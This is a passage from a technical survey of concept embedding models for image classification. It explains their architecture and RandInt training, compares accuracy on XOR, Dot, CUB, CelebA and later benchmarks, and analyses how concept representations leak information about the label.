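The matrices $W$ and constants $b$ are learned weights, and each concept has its own. The function $a$ is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Deeper networks could replace these single layers, but 112 concepts need 224 layers, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted to limit the growth in the number of weights. With $m = 16$, each layer has 272 weights, or about 61,000 for all 224. Every vector is computed from the same 16 numbers, so nothing in the architecture requires the vector for "white tail" to contain information about the tail.

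A scoring function then computes the probability that the concept is present:

$$\hat p_i = \sigma\big(W_s\,[\hat{\mathbf c}_i^+, \hat{\mathbf c}_i^-] + b_s\big).$$

The square brackets join the two vectors end to end, so the score can depend on evidence both for and against the concept. All concepts share the weights $W_s$ and $b_s$, again to save parameters. With $m = 16$, the scoring function has only 33 parameters for the whole model. Because the function is shared, the layers of every concept must learn to represent presence in the same format. The official software also allows a separate scoring function for each concept.

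### Mixing the two vectors

The model next combines the two vectors into one, using the probability as the mixing weight:

$$\hat{\mathbf c}_i = (1 - \hat p_i) \cdot \hat{\mathbf c}_i^- + \hat p_i \cdot \hat{\mathbf c}_i^+.$$

If the probability is 1, the result is the "present" vector, and if it is 0, the "absent" vector. Any probability in between gives a point on the straight line connecting them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose this design for two reasons. First, the label depends on the "present" vector when the concept is present and on the "absent" vector when it isn't, so the two should acquire different meanings. Second, a person can intervene simply by setting $\hat p_i := c_i$, where $c_i$ is the value they supply, and computing the mixture again. The first reason holds fully only when the probability is exactly 0 or 1, because any other probability mixes both vectors.

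The plain bottleneck model is a special case of this formula in which the "present" vector is fixed at the single number 1 and the "absent" vector at 0, so the mixture reduces to $\hat p_i$ (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023, *Learning to Receive Help*).

The model joins the $k$ mixed vectors end to end into a bottleneck of $k \cdot m$ numbers, which for CUB is $112 \times 16 = 1{,}792$. A hybrid CBM of the same size would have 112 named units and 1,680 unnamed ones. In a CEM, every number belongs to a named concept's vector, and changing that concept's probability changes all 16 numbers in the vector.

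The label predictor is a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplies each of the 1,792 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues followed Koh and colleagues in choosing a linear layer because it is easy to interpret, though the architecture also works with more complex predictors. Each weight in a plain CBM applies to a whole concept, such as "black wings". A CEM has a separate weight for each of the 16 unnamed coordinates of a concept's vector, so a person has to add up 16 products to find how much the concept contributed.

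### One concept, two photographs

Suppose that $m = 2$ and the concept is "large". For one photograph, the network computes $\hat{\mathbf c}^+ = (2, 0)$ and $\hat{\mathbf c}^- = (0, 1)$. If the scoring weights are $(1, 1, 0, -4.2)$ and the constant is zero, the logit is $2 - 4.2 = -2.2$, and the sigmoid converts it into a probability of 0.1. The mixture is

$$0.1 \cdot (2, 0) + 0.9 \cdot (0, 1) = (0.2,\ 0.9).$$

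If the label predictor's weights for "raven" are $(1, -1)$, the concept adds $0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7$ to the "raven" score. A birdwatcher who sees that the bird is large sets the probability to 1. The mixture becomes $(2, 0)$, and the concept now adds 2.

For a second photograph, the same model computes $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. The logit is $1 + 1 - 4.2 = -2.2$, so the probability is again 0.1, but the concept has a different effect on the score.

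| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| "Present" vector | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| "Absent" vector | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Probability of "large" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mixed vector | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.1, 1.0) |
| Contribution to "raven" | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Contribution after a person sets "large" to 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both vectors depend on the input, so "present" is a different vector for each photograph. Writing $w$ for the label predictor's weights on this concept, its contribution is

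$$w \cdot \hat{\mathbf c} = w \cdot \hat{\mathbf c}^- + \hat p\; w \cdot (\hat{\mathbf c}^+ - \hat{\mathbf c}^-).$$

The factor that multiplies $\hat p$ acts as the concept's weight in a plain linear model. It is 3 for the first photograph and 1 for the second, whereas a plain CBM uses the same weight for "large" in every photograph. If neither vector varied between photographs, this factor would be constant, and the CEM could compute only what a plain CBM with a linear label predictor can. The CEM's additional capacity therefore comes entirely from the vectors' dependence on the input.

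Because of this dependence, two photographs with identical probabilities can get different labels, which cannot happen in a plain CBM. The list of probabilities would not show the user why. For a CUB photograph, the user sees 112 probabilities, but the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers computed from those probabilities and the vectors.

A concept's vector still depends on the input after a person corrects the concept prediction, because the person chooses between two vectors that the network computed from that input (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025, *V-CEM*). In a plain CBM, by contrast, a correction inserts the same constant for every input (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*). Both groups have designed variants in which "present" and "absent" each have a learned vector that is the same for all inputs. The variant in *Avoiding Leakage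 Poisoning* adds an input-dependent part to this fixed vector and shrinks that part when the concept prediction is uncertain.

The two-vector scheme also extends to concepts with more than two values, such as a wing colour that could be red, brown or black. In PyTorch Concepts, a software library for concept-based models, each possible value can have its own vector (*Source code for torch_concepts.nn.modules.high.models.cem*).

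### The training loss

The parts of the model learn jointly. Training minimizes a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, averaged over the training examples:

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{(x, y, c)}\Big[ \mathcal L_{\text{task}}\big(y, f(g(x))\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal L_{\text{concept}}\big(c, \hat p(x)\big) \Big].$$

Here $g$ maps the photograph to the 1,792 numbers, and $f$ is the label predictor. The parameter $\alpha > 0$ has the same role as $\lambda$ in a jointly trained CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set it to 5 for CUB and to 1 for their other datasets. On the image datasets, they also reweighted the concept loss to compensate for concepts that are mostly absent or mostly present. In their software, $\alpha$ defaults to 0.01, so a model trained on CUB with that setting would give the concept labels one five-hundredth of their weight in the published experiment.

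The concept loss supervises the vectors only indirectly. It compares each concept's probability with its label, and the model computes that probability from 32 numbers. Many different pairs of vectors produce the same probability, as the two photographs in the example show, so the task loss can adjust the vectors to help predict the species without changing the probability.

Training adjusts the weights using the gradients of the loss. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the mixed vector. By the mixing formula, the "present" vector directly receives $\hat p\,\delta$ and the "absent" vector $(1 - \hat p)\,\delta$. If a concept is present but the model gives it a probability of 0.1, nine tenths of this signal goes to the "absent" vector. The "present" vector then learns little about the label from that photograph, even though a person correcting the mistake would select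 it.

### RandInt

To prepare the model for such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced RandInt, which makes random concept interventions during training. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model computes the two vectors and the probability $\hat p_i$ for every concept.
2. For each concept independently, the training program draws a random number and, with probability $p_{\text{int}} = 0.25$, replaces $\hat p_i$ with the true label $c_i$ in the mixing formula.
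3. The label predictor computes the species from the resulting mixture of corrected and uncorrected concepts.
4. The task loss compares this prediction with the true species, the concept loss compares the original probabilities with the concept labels, and both update the weights.

On CUB, the program therefore corrects an average of 28 of the 112 concepts, chosen at random each time. After training, the model uses its own predicted probabilities for the mixing unless a person intervenes.

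The replacement changes which vectors the task loss trains. The table shows this for a concept that is present and has a predicted probability of 0.1.

| | Task loss, "present" vector | Task loss, "absent" vector | Concept loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability kept | 0.1 of the gradient | 0.9 of the gradient | Updates both vectors |
| Probability replaced by the true label | All of the gradient | None | Updates both vectors |

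When the model keeps its predicted probability $\hat p_i$, the task loss also affects both vectors through $\hat p_i$, because the scoring function computes it from them. When the true label replaces $\hat p_i$, the task loss no longer affects the vectors this way, because the label is a constant. The concept loss still affects both vectors through the scoring function, so it updates even the unselected vector.

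Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare RandInt with dropout, a standard technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. Dropout roughly averages over a very large number of smaller networks that share weights. In RandInt, each concept is either corrected or not, which makes $2^{112}$ possible combinations on CUB, and the trained model resembles an average over all of them. Unlike dropout, which removes information so that the network learns to manage without any single unit, RandInt supplies correct information that the network learns to use.

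In a plain CBM, RandInt can work more like dropout. It replaces a concept's value with a constant 0 or 1, so the task loss can change only the label predictor's weights, not improve the concept's representation. If the concepts are incomplete, the label predictor may learn to depend less on them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on CUB and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces for which they provided six concepts that were not enough to determine the label. RandInt slightly improved the plain models' response to corrections on CUB but weakened it on CelebA. In a CEM, the task loss can still change the selected vector, adapting it to the cases in which a person would select it.

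The value of 0.25 comes from a comparison of several settings on CUB. Raising $p_{\text{int}}$ made the model respond better to corrections, but this benefit levelled off at about 0.25. Higher values also slightly lowered the model's task accuracy without corrections.

RandInt treats all concepts as equally likely to be corrected, although a person would probably concentrate on some of them. It also penalizes a wrong label equally whether the model has received one correction or fifty, so training does not specifically push the model to improve as it receives more corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues identified these weaknesses in 2023 and proposed the intervention-aware CEM, or IntCEM, which has almost the same architecture. During training, IntCEM learns to select which concept should be corrected next, and the penalty for a wrong label grows with the number of corrections the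 model has received.

### Size and cost

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used vectors of 16 numbers on CUB and CelebA, and vectors of 128 numbers on small artificial datasets with only two or three concepts. To test the effect of size, they trained models with different values of $m$ on CelebA and on a version of CUB with a quarter of the concepts, where the bottleneck is narrower and short vectors should do more harm. Accuracy improved little above 8 to 16 numbers per vector, and larger vectors did not make corrections more effective. Even with two numbers per vector, the CEM was less than 1.5 percentage points behind an ordinary network of the same size on the reduced CUB task. The researchers concluded that performance is stable unless the vectors have about four numbers or fewer.

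Most of the weights that the design adds after the image network are in the label predictor. For 200 species, a linear layer needs about 359,000 weights to process 1,792 numbers, compared with about 23,000 for the 112 numbers in a plain CBM. The extra computation is still small relative to that of the image network. On CUB and CelebA, one pass through the training data took less than 10% longer than for a plain CBM, and the number of passes before training converged did not differ significantly. RandInt adds almost no computation, since it only requires multiplying the probabilities by a random mask of zeros and ones and filling the gaps with the true labels.

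Later researchers have largely kept these settings. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) trains CEMs on breast ultrasound images with vectors of 16 numbers, a linear label predictor and $p_{\text{int}} = 0.25$, but uses a separate scoring function for each concept. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) divides concepts into sub-concepts, but keeps RandInt and still corrects a top-level concept by choosing between two vectors.

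### Concepts as probability distributions

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, use vectors for a different purpose, which is to show when a concept is ambiguous because, for example, the bird's legs are outside the picture. Their model represents each concept by a normal distribution over vectors, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate that the network computes from the photograph. Each concept also has two learned anchor points, $z^+$ for "present" and $z^-$ for "absent", which are the same for all photographs. For a vector $z$ drawn from the distribution, the probability that the concept is present depends on which anchor is closer:

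$$p(c = 1 \mid z) = \sigma\Big(a\big(\lVert z - z^- \rVert - \lVert z - z^+ \rVert\big)\Big),$$

where $a > 0$ is a learned scale. The model averages this over several draws and reports the spread of the distribution as the concept's uncertainty. It can therefore distinguish between two photographs with the same probability if one shows the relevant body part more clearly. A correction replaces the drawn vectors with an anchor, so, unlike in a CEM, the corrected concept no longer depends on the photograph.

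The two parts of the probabilistic model are trained one after the other, so the task loss doesn't shape the concept vectors as it does in a CEM. Kim, Jung and colleagues attribute the model's lower task accuracy on CUB (71.8%, compared with 75.9% for a CEM) to this difference. Their model was also smaller, with 12.5 million parameters compared with 15.6 million. When they covered a square in the middle of each photograph, the probabilistic model's uncertainty rose more reliably than that of the models they compared it with. But *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) found that, in randomly chosen test images, the probabilistic model often assigned low uncertainty to concepts that were hard to see, though the paper describes these examples as limited in scope.

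## Do concept embeddings remove the cost in accuracy?

A concept bottleneck model can be less accurate than an ordinary network for two reasons. Its concepts may lack information about the label, as with the classifier that must recognise reptiles without a concept for "scales". Or the concepts may contain all the information, but the label predictor, usually a linear layer, can't combine them correctly because some rules can't be written as a weighted sum of concept values. Concept embeddings can help with both problems because their vectors depend on the input and not only on whether the concept is present. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested CEMs on five tasks. Three are artificial and follow exact rules, so it is possible to calculate the highest accuracy a model can reach from the concepts alone.

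### Four tasks with known limits

In the XOR task (short for "exclusive or"), the input is a pair of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each of the two concepts is present if its number is above 0.5, and the label is "yes" if exactly one concept is present. The concepts therefore determine the label completely. A linear predictor computes a score $s = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + b$ and answers "yes" when the score is positive. Whatever the weights,

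$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1),$$

since both sides equal $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$. A correct rule needs both scores on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, which is impossible. Some linear rules get three of the four combinations right, but the cross-entropy loss is lowest when all four scores are zero, so training pushes the predictor towards guessing. A small non-linear predictor could solve the task from the same two values.

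The Trigonometry task has the opposite problem, because its concepts don't always determine the label. The task generates three hidden random numbers and computes seven input values from them using sines, cosines and squares. Each concept records whether one hidden number is positive, and the label records whether the sum of the first two is positive. Hidden values of 3 and −1 produce the same concepts as 1 and −3 but the opposite label. The concepts determine the label when the first two numbers have the same sign, which happens half the time. Otherwise, both labels are equally likely. The best rule for predicting the label from the concepts is therefore right 75% of the time, and a linear predictor can express it.

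The Dot task combines both problems. Each input consists of the sum and difference of two random arrows in a plane. The first concept is present if the first arrow points within 90° of a fixed direction, and the second is present if the second arrow points within 90° of the opposite direction. The label is "yes" if the two arrows point within 90° of each other.

Suppose that both arrows lie in the same half of the plane, on one side of the line perpendicular to the fixed direction. Each angle is then equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 180°. In a square representing all possible pairs of angles, the pairs that differ by more than 90° fill two corner triangles with a quarter of the total area, so the answer is "yes" in 75% of cases. If the arrows lie in opposite halves, reversing one of them gives the previous case with the answer flipped, so "yes" is right only 25% of the time.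 The best rule is to answer "yes" only when both arrows are in the same half, which is right 75% of the time. Because the concepts refer to opposite directions, the arrows are in the same half when exactly one concept is present. This is the XOR rule again, which a linear predictor can't express. The best linear rule matches it on three of the four combinations, so its accuracy is $(3 \times 75\% + 25\%)/4 = 62.5\%$.

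CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, shows the effect of missing information on real images. From its 40 yes-or-no attributes, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose the eight that divide the faces most evenly. Together they define $2^8 = 256$ classes, but the models receive labels for only six of the attributes as concepts. Perfect knowledge of those six still leaves four possible classes. If the other two attributes were balanced and independent of the rest, the best guess would be right one time in four. A linear predictor can match six attributes to a class, so the predictor doesn't limit accuracy here.

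### The results in 2022

The fifth task was the CUB bird dataset with 112 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the CEM with jointly trained hard, soft and hybrid CBMs and with an ordinary network trained without concept labels. All five models had a linear label predictor and image networks of the same capacity. The hybrid's bottleneck was as wide as the CEM's, and the ordinary network was the hybrid with its concept loss switched off. They trained each model five times from different random starting points, and the table gives the average task accuracy in percent. Its second column shows the highest accuracy possible for any rule, linear or not, that receives only the true concept labels.

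| Task | Limit with true concepts | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100 | 51.33 | 51.42 | 99.23 | 99.17 | 99.33 |
| Trigonometry | 75 | 77.77 | 98.37 | 98.67 | 98.43 | 98.47 |
| Dot | 75 | 48.00 | 48.17 | 96.67 | 97.13 | 97.57 |
| CUB | 100 | 67.11 | 72.98 | 70.70 | 77.11 | 73.41 |
| CelebA | about 25 | 24.23 | 25.07 | 30.24 | 30.63 | 26.80 |

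On XOR, the hard and soft CBMs did little better than guessing, as the calculation predicts. The CEM reached 99.17% accuracy with the same kind of linear predictor, which is possible only if the vectors contain information about how the two concepts combine. This result is only weak evidence against scalar concepts themselves, because a non-linear label predictor would also have removed the problem.

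On Trigonometry, the hard CBM came close to its limit of 75%; with only 600 test examples, a difference of a few points can be chance. The soft CBM reached 98.37% without any vectors. Its probability for a concept can be near 1 when the hidden number is large and nearer 0.5 when it is small, so two probabilities together show which number is larger. The concept labels don't contain this information, so this is leakage. It was enough to remove the loss of accuracy on Trigonometry but not on Dot, where a single number per concept can't easily record the direction of an arrow and a linear layer can't multiply the two values. The CEM's accuracy of 97.13% is far above the limit of 75%, so its vectors must contain information that the true concepts lack.

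The artificial tasks were designed to show differences between these kinds of model, so the photographs are a better test of practical value. On CUB, the CEM was 4.1 percentage points more accurate than the soft CBM and 3.7 points more accurate than the ordinary network. The CEM's 95% confidence interval (75.9% to 78.1%) barely overlaps with the soft CBM's (70.4% to 76.3%). On CelebA, the CEM was 5.6 points more accurate than the soft CBM and 3.8 points more accurate than the ordinary network, but no model did well. Even the ordinary network, which has no concept bottleneck, classified only about a quarter of the faces correctly, so much of the difficulty lies in the task itself, which has 256 classes, images of only 64 by 64 pixels and about 16,900 photographs. With a smaller image network, ResNet-18, accuracies were lower on both photograph datasets, but the models ranked in the same order.

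The CEM's lead over the ordinary network comes partly from the concept labels, which gave the CEM extra information during training. The hybrid CBM, which also learned from concept labels, beat the ordinary network on CelebA by nearly as much. Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2020 when they trained a network to predict concepts as a side task.

Hybrids roughly matched CEMs on accuracy, with a difference of less than half a percentage point on four of the five tasks. On CUB, the hybrid's average was 6.4 points lower, but its runs varied so much that its confidence interval, from 64.3% to 77.7%, includes the CEM's average. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from the additional capacity rather than from its division into "present" and "absent" vectors. That division matters more for corrections by a person and for how closely the representations follow the concept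 labels, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured with a concept alignment score.

### Training with fewer concepts

If embeddings make up for missing information, their advantage should grow as the list of concepts shrinks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on CUB by training the models on random subsets of the 112 concepts, five of each size. CEMs and hybrids lost only a little accuracy as concepts were removed, while hard and soft CBMs lost much more. In a separate experiment with 28 concepts, a quarter of the list, the CEM reached 76.76% accuracy, almost as high as with the full list, and the hybrid reached 77.15%.

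In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found the same pattern in new experiments with three training runs per model. On CUB with a quarter of the concepts, the soft CBM's accuracy fell to 56.46%, while the CEM reached 74.42%, the hybrid 72.13% and an ordinary network 71.42%. They also tested Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a collection of animal photographs with 50 classes and 85 concepts. With a tenth of those concepts, the soft CBM's accuracy dropped from 87.52% to 76.28%, but the CEM's only from 91.07% to 90.12%.

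This robustness reduces the work of labelling, since a developer can leave out concepts without losing much accuracy. It also makes a CEM's accuracy a poor guide to whether its list of concepts is adequate. The model identifies the right species about as often with 28 concepts as with 112, but the shorter list of probabilities gives a user far less information for understanding the prediction.

### Do scalar concepts discard too much information?

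Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed that the gap depends on how much information passes through the bottleneck. They used the information plane method, which tracks the mutual information $I(X;\hat C)$ between the input and the bottleneck's values $\hat C$, and the mutual information $I(\hat C;Y)$ between those values and the task label, during training. They expected a narrow bottleneck to discard information about the input to fit the concept labels, and to lose information about the task label in the process.

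In the researchers' plots, $I(X;\hat C)$ rose throughout training for CEMs and hybrids, while hard and soft CBMs tended to lose information about the input. The researchers called this a plausible explanation for the difference in accuracy. But the ordinary network also lost information, and it still reached 99.33% on XOR and 97.57% on Dot. So losing information about the input isn't enough to make a model inaccurate. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the lost information is relevant to the label.

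The measurements are also uncertain. A trained network always computes the same values from the same input, and for continuous values this makes the mutual information infinite. To get a finite number, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added artificial noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and estimated the information from the distances between the bottleneck values of $n$ examples. Apart from terms that depend only on the noise and the width of the layer, the estimate is

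$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \hat c^{(i)} - \hat c^{(j)}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right).$$

The estimate is large when the examples lie far apart relative to the noise, so the same layer appears to hold more information with less noise. The researchers noted that the estimate also grows with the number of values in the layer. To compensate, they set the variance of the noise to one hundredth of that number, which on CUB gives 17.92 for a CEM with 1,792 values and 1.12 for a plain CBM with 112. The comparison between the two models therefore depends on this scaling.

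The formula also makes the estimate depend on the scale of a layer's values. If every value doubled, the distances would double and the estimate would rise, although the layer would contain the same information. The numbers in a CEM's vectors can grow without limit during training, whereas a soft CBM's probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so a rising curve for the CEM may partly reflect larger numbers.

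Later experiments also weaken the explanation. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, added a training penalty that reduces the information concepts carry about the input. If high accuracy came from keeping that information, the penalty should have lowered it. On CUB, the penalty instead raised the accuracy of a jointly trained soft CBM from 70.8% to 72.7%, and that of IntCEM, the intervention-aware version of the CEM, from 75.9% to 77.8%. On AwA2, however, one form of the penalty lowered the accuracy of an independently trained hard CBM from 83.6% to 82.3%. The results suggest that a bottleneck can discard much of the information about the input without losing accuracy, as long as it keeps what the label depends on.

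### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Several other groups have since trained CEMs and soft CBMs under equal conditions. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) used ResNet-50, an image network from the same family as the one in the 2022 experiments. It tested the models on CUB and on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, two photograph collections whose concepts are parts of objects. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) used the smaller ResNet-18 and trained the models on two versions of the concept labels. The usual version gives every bird of a species the same labels, while the other keeps the crowdworkers' original labels for each photograph. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also used ResNet-18 for CUB, and a small two-layer network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny images with 10 and 100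 classes. The table gives task accuracy in percent and also includes the 2025 results.

| Comparison | Task | Soft CBM | CEM | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025 | CUB | 71.0 | 76.7 | 71.2 |
| | CUB, a quarter of the concepts | 56.5 | 74.4 | 71.4 |
| | AwA2 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 89.2 |
| | AwA2, a tenth of the concepts | 76.3 | 90.1 | 89.3 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 77.0 | 80.1 | 80.8 |
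| | CelebA | 24.2 | 34.9 | 25.4 |
| Alshami and colleagues | CUB | 70 | 73 | 73 |
| | PartImageNet | 71 | 75 | 77 |
| | Pascal-Part | 80 | 81 | 89 |
| Saralajew and colleagues | CUB, labels per species | 72.6 | 76.9 | – |
| | CUB, labels per photograph | 58.2 | 67.5 | – |
| *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* | CUB | 67.5 | 69.6 | – |
| | CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 70.8 | – |
| | CIFAR-100 | 39.3 | 42.4 | – |

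The CEM is more accurate than the soft CBM in every row. With the full list of species-level concepts on CUB, it leads by 2 to 6 percentage points. The lead is widest where the concepts are incomplete, up to 18 points on CUB with a quarter of them. In the 2025 results on the full CUB task, the two models were about equally good at ranking photographs with a concept above those without it (89.6 for the CEM and 89.8 for the soft CBM, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect), so better recognition of the concepts can't explain the CEM's lead. On CelebA, the CEM scored 87.8 and the soft CBM 80.1, so better concept predictions may have contributed to the CEM's lead there.

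The evidence that CEMs are more accurate than ordinary networks is weaker. CEMs win five of the nine comparisons in the table, and all five come from the group that developed CEMs. Alshami and colleagues found that CEMs matched ordinary networks on CUB and scored eight points lower on Pascal-Part.

Results on PartImageNet show how much accuracy can come from information outside the concept labels. The dataset has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a model given the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. Hard CBMs reached 9% to 10%. The soft CBM reached 71%, so most of the accuracy came from extra information leaked through the single number it uses for each concept. Using the CEM's vectors instead added only four points.

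CUB has a similar problem without the species-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on the true labels of each photograph, and the best one named the right species 37.5% of the time. These labels are noisy, so the figure is not a strict limit, but the CEM's accuracy was 30 percentage points higher. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that researchers should not infer too much from small differences in accuracy on CUB.

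Some newer models have also matched CEMs on CUB while passing only zeros and ones to the label predictor. The model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* first estimates which typical combination of concepts a photograph shows, such as black wings with a black body, and uses this to predict the individual concepts. It reached 72.35% accuracy, compared with 69.57% for the CEM. Galliamov and colleagues measured 76.1% for an autoregressive CBM, which predicts concepts one after another using the earlier ones, and 75.9% for IntCEM. The latent class and autoregressive models both use the way concepts occur together, which works well on CUB because all birds of a species share one list of concepts. This doesn't help when the list lacks the necessary information, and the autoregressive model was among the hard CBMs that failed on PartImageNet.

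*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) tested another alternative that keeps scalar concepts. A selector network uses the image to pick one of up to five formulas, and that formula computes the label from the concept values. On many of the paper's tasks, these simple formulas matched or beat neural networks used as label predictors. Choosing among several formulas also recovered accuracy on versions of CUB and AwA2 with incomplete concepts. Embeddings are therefore only one of several remedies when a linear layer can't combine the concepts.

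### Modern image encoders

Models with scalar concepts have gained a great deal from image encoders newer than the ResNet family, which dates from 2015. A table of published results in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, 2026) lists two recent models that use vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and reach 84.25% and 86.73% on CUB. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares a concept model with an ordinary classifier on four such encoders. With DINOv2, the concept model reached 84.6% and the ordinary classifier 86.7%. With SigLIP2, the concept model reached only 77.8%, almost six points below the ordinary classifier. The most accurate of these concept models is almost 10 points above the CEM of 2022, which reached 77.1% with a ResNet, but the one with SigLIP2 is less than one point above it. None of these newer results includes a CEM, and the models don't all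 use the 112 standard concepts, so the results can't show whether vectors would still help.

Whether a CEM appears to lose accuracy also depends on the choice of encoder and training. The ordinary network in the 2025 comparison scored 71.2% on CUB, and a CEM beat it easily. Galliamov and colleagues' reference network scored 91.9%, 16 points above their IntCEM, though on AwA2 their gap was less than one point. Giving all models equal capacity, as in 2022, is a fair way to isolate the effect of the concept representation, but it doesn't show that a CEM matches the best classifier someone could train for the task.

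High accuracy on a modern encoder may also owe nothing to the concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, examined models that compute scalar concepts from an encoder's features $h$ with one linear layer and the label with another. The two steps amount to

$$W_f\,(W_c\,h) = (W_f W_c)\,h = W h,$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier on the features. With enough concepts, such a model can be as accurate as that classifier, whatever the concepts are called. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters or with terms from Roman law, the models still classified over 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Their remedy was a non-linear layer between the features and the concepts, which made accuracy depend on the choice of concepts again. To recover the accuracy this costs, they trained the label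 predictor to imitate an ordinary classifier on the same features. The resulting model is the one that reached 86.73% on CUB in Cagliyan's table.

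## What else does a concept embedding encode?

The CEM's accuracy on the Dot task showed that its vectors contain information that the true concepts lack. This information raises accuracy but does not appear in the list of probabilities that a user sees. Researchers disagree about whether that is acceptable. They also need to know what the extra information is and how to measure it.

### Two kinds of leakage

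Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage by comparing a concept's representation with its true label. Let $C_i$ be the true label of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the number or vector that the model computes for it, and $Y$ the task label. Task leakage occurs when

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

and inter-concept leakage occurs when, for some other concept $j$,

$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

The right-hand sides are necessary because true concepts are informative too. Knowing that a bird has black wings makes both "raven" and a black beak more likely. Leakage is only the information that a concept's vector provides beyond what the true concept provides. Suppose a label is "yes" when at least one of two independent concepts is present, and each is present half the time. The label then has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and the true value of one concept removes 0.31 of them. If the model's vector for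 that concept revealed the label exactly, it would remove all 0.81 bits, so 0.5 bits would be leakage.

Both inequalities compare total amounts of information, so they can miss leakage in a vector that represents its own concept badly. Such a vector may have lost as much information about that concept as it gained through leakage.

### Leakage through single probabilities

The problem predates concept embeddings. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that concept values encode extra information when the label loss helps train the encoder. Mahinpei and colleagues showed the same year that this leakage also occurs in sequential training, where the encoder is trained without the task label.

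Mahinpei and colleagues used images of handwritten digits, half of them odd and half even, with the two concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, so both concepts were absent from every image and their true labels could not help tell odd digits from even ones. A predictor given those labels would be right 50% of the time. They trained an encoder on the two concepts, froze it, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the encoder's two probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time.

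Leakage occurs because a probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". An encoder can correctly give every image a low value and still give some digits lower values than others. In this experiment, the two values correlated strongly with the main direction in which the images differed (−0.72 and −0.67), and position along that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. Meaningless concepts, defined by random planes through the space of images, leaked in the same way, and leakage grew with their number. Even when Mahinpei and colleagues used only zeros and ones as concept values, a modest number of random concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. The fact that a concept's value helps predict a label is therefore not evidence that the concept itself is related to the label.

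### A proof from the XOR task

A CEM represents each concept with a vector, which can hold more extra information than a single probability. The XOR task, in which the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, makes it possible to prove that a CEM uses this extra capacity.

Suppose that each vector depended only on its own concept. The linear label predictor's score would then be

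$$s(c_1, c_2) = a_1(c_1) + a_2(c_2) + b,$$

where $a_i(c_i)$ is the contribution of concept $i$. Whatever the vectors contain, this score obeys the equation that made XOR unsolvable for a linear predictor with scalar concepts:

$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1).$$

The model must therefore get at least one of the four combinations wrong. If the combinations are equally common, its accuracy is at most 75%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured 99.17% for the CEM, so at least one vector depends on more than its own concept.

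Accuracy still can't exceed 75% if each vector also records how strongly its own concept is present. In this task, each concept is present when an input number is above 0.5, so its vector might contain the number itself. The equation still holds with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in place of $c_1$ and $c_2$, for any low and high value of each number, so the model gets at least one of the four combinations of these values wrong. One concept's vector must therefore vary with the input that determines the other concept.

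The result also meets the definition of task leakage. The true value of one concept gives no information about an XOR label, so $I(C_i;Y) = 0$. A model that is always right has a higher average score for "yes" examples than for "no" examples. The score is the sum of the two concepts' contributions and a constant, so at least one contribution must also be higher on average for "yes" examples, and that concept's vector then carries information about the label. The CEM got about five of the 600 test examples wrong, too few to change this conclusion unless their scores were extreme.

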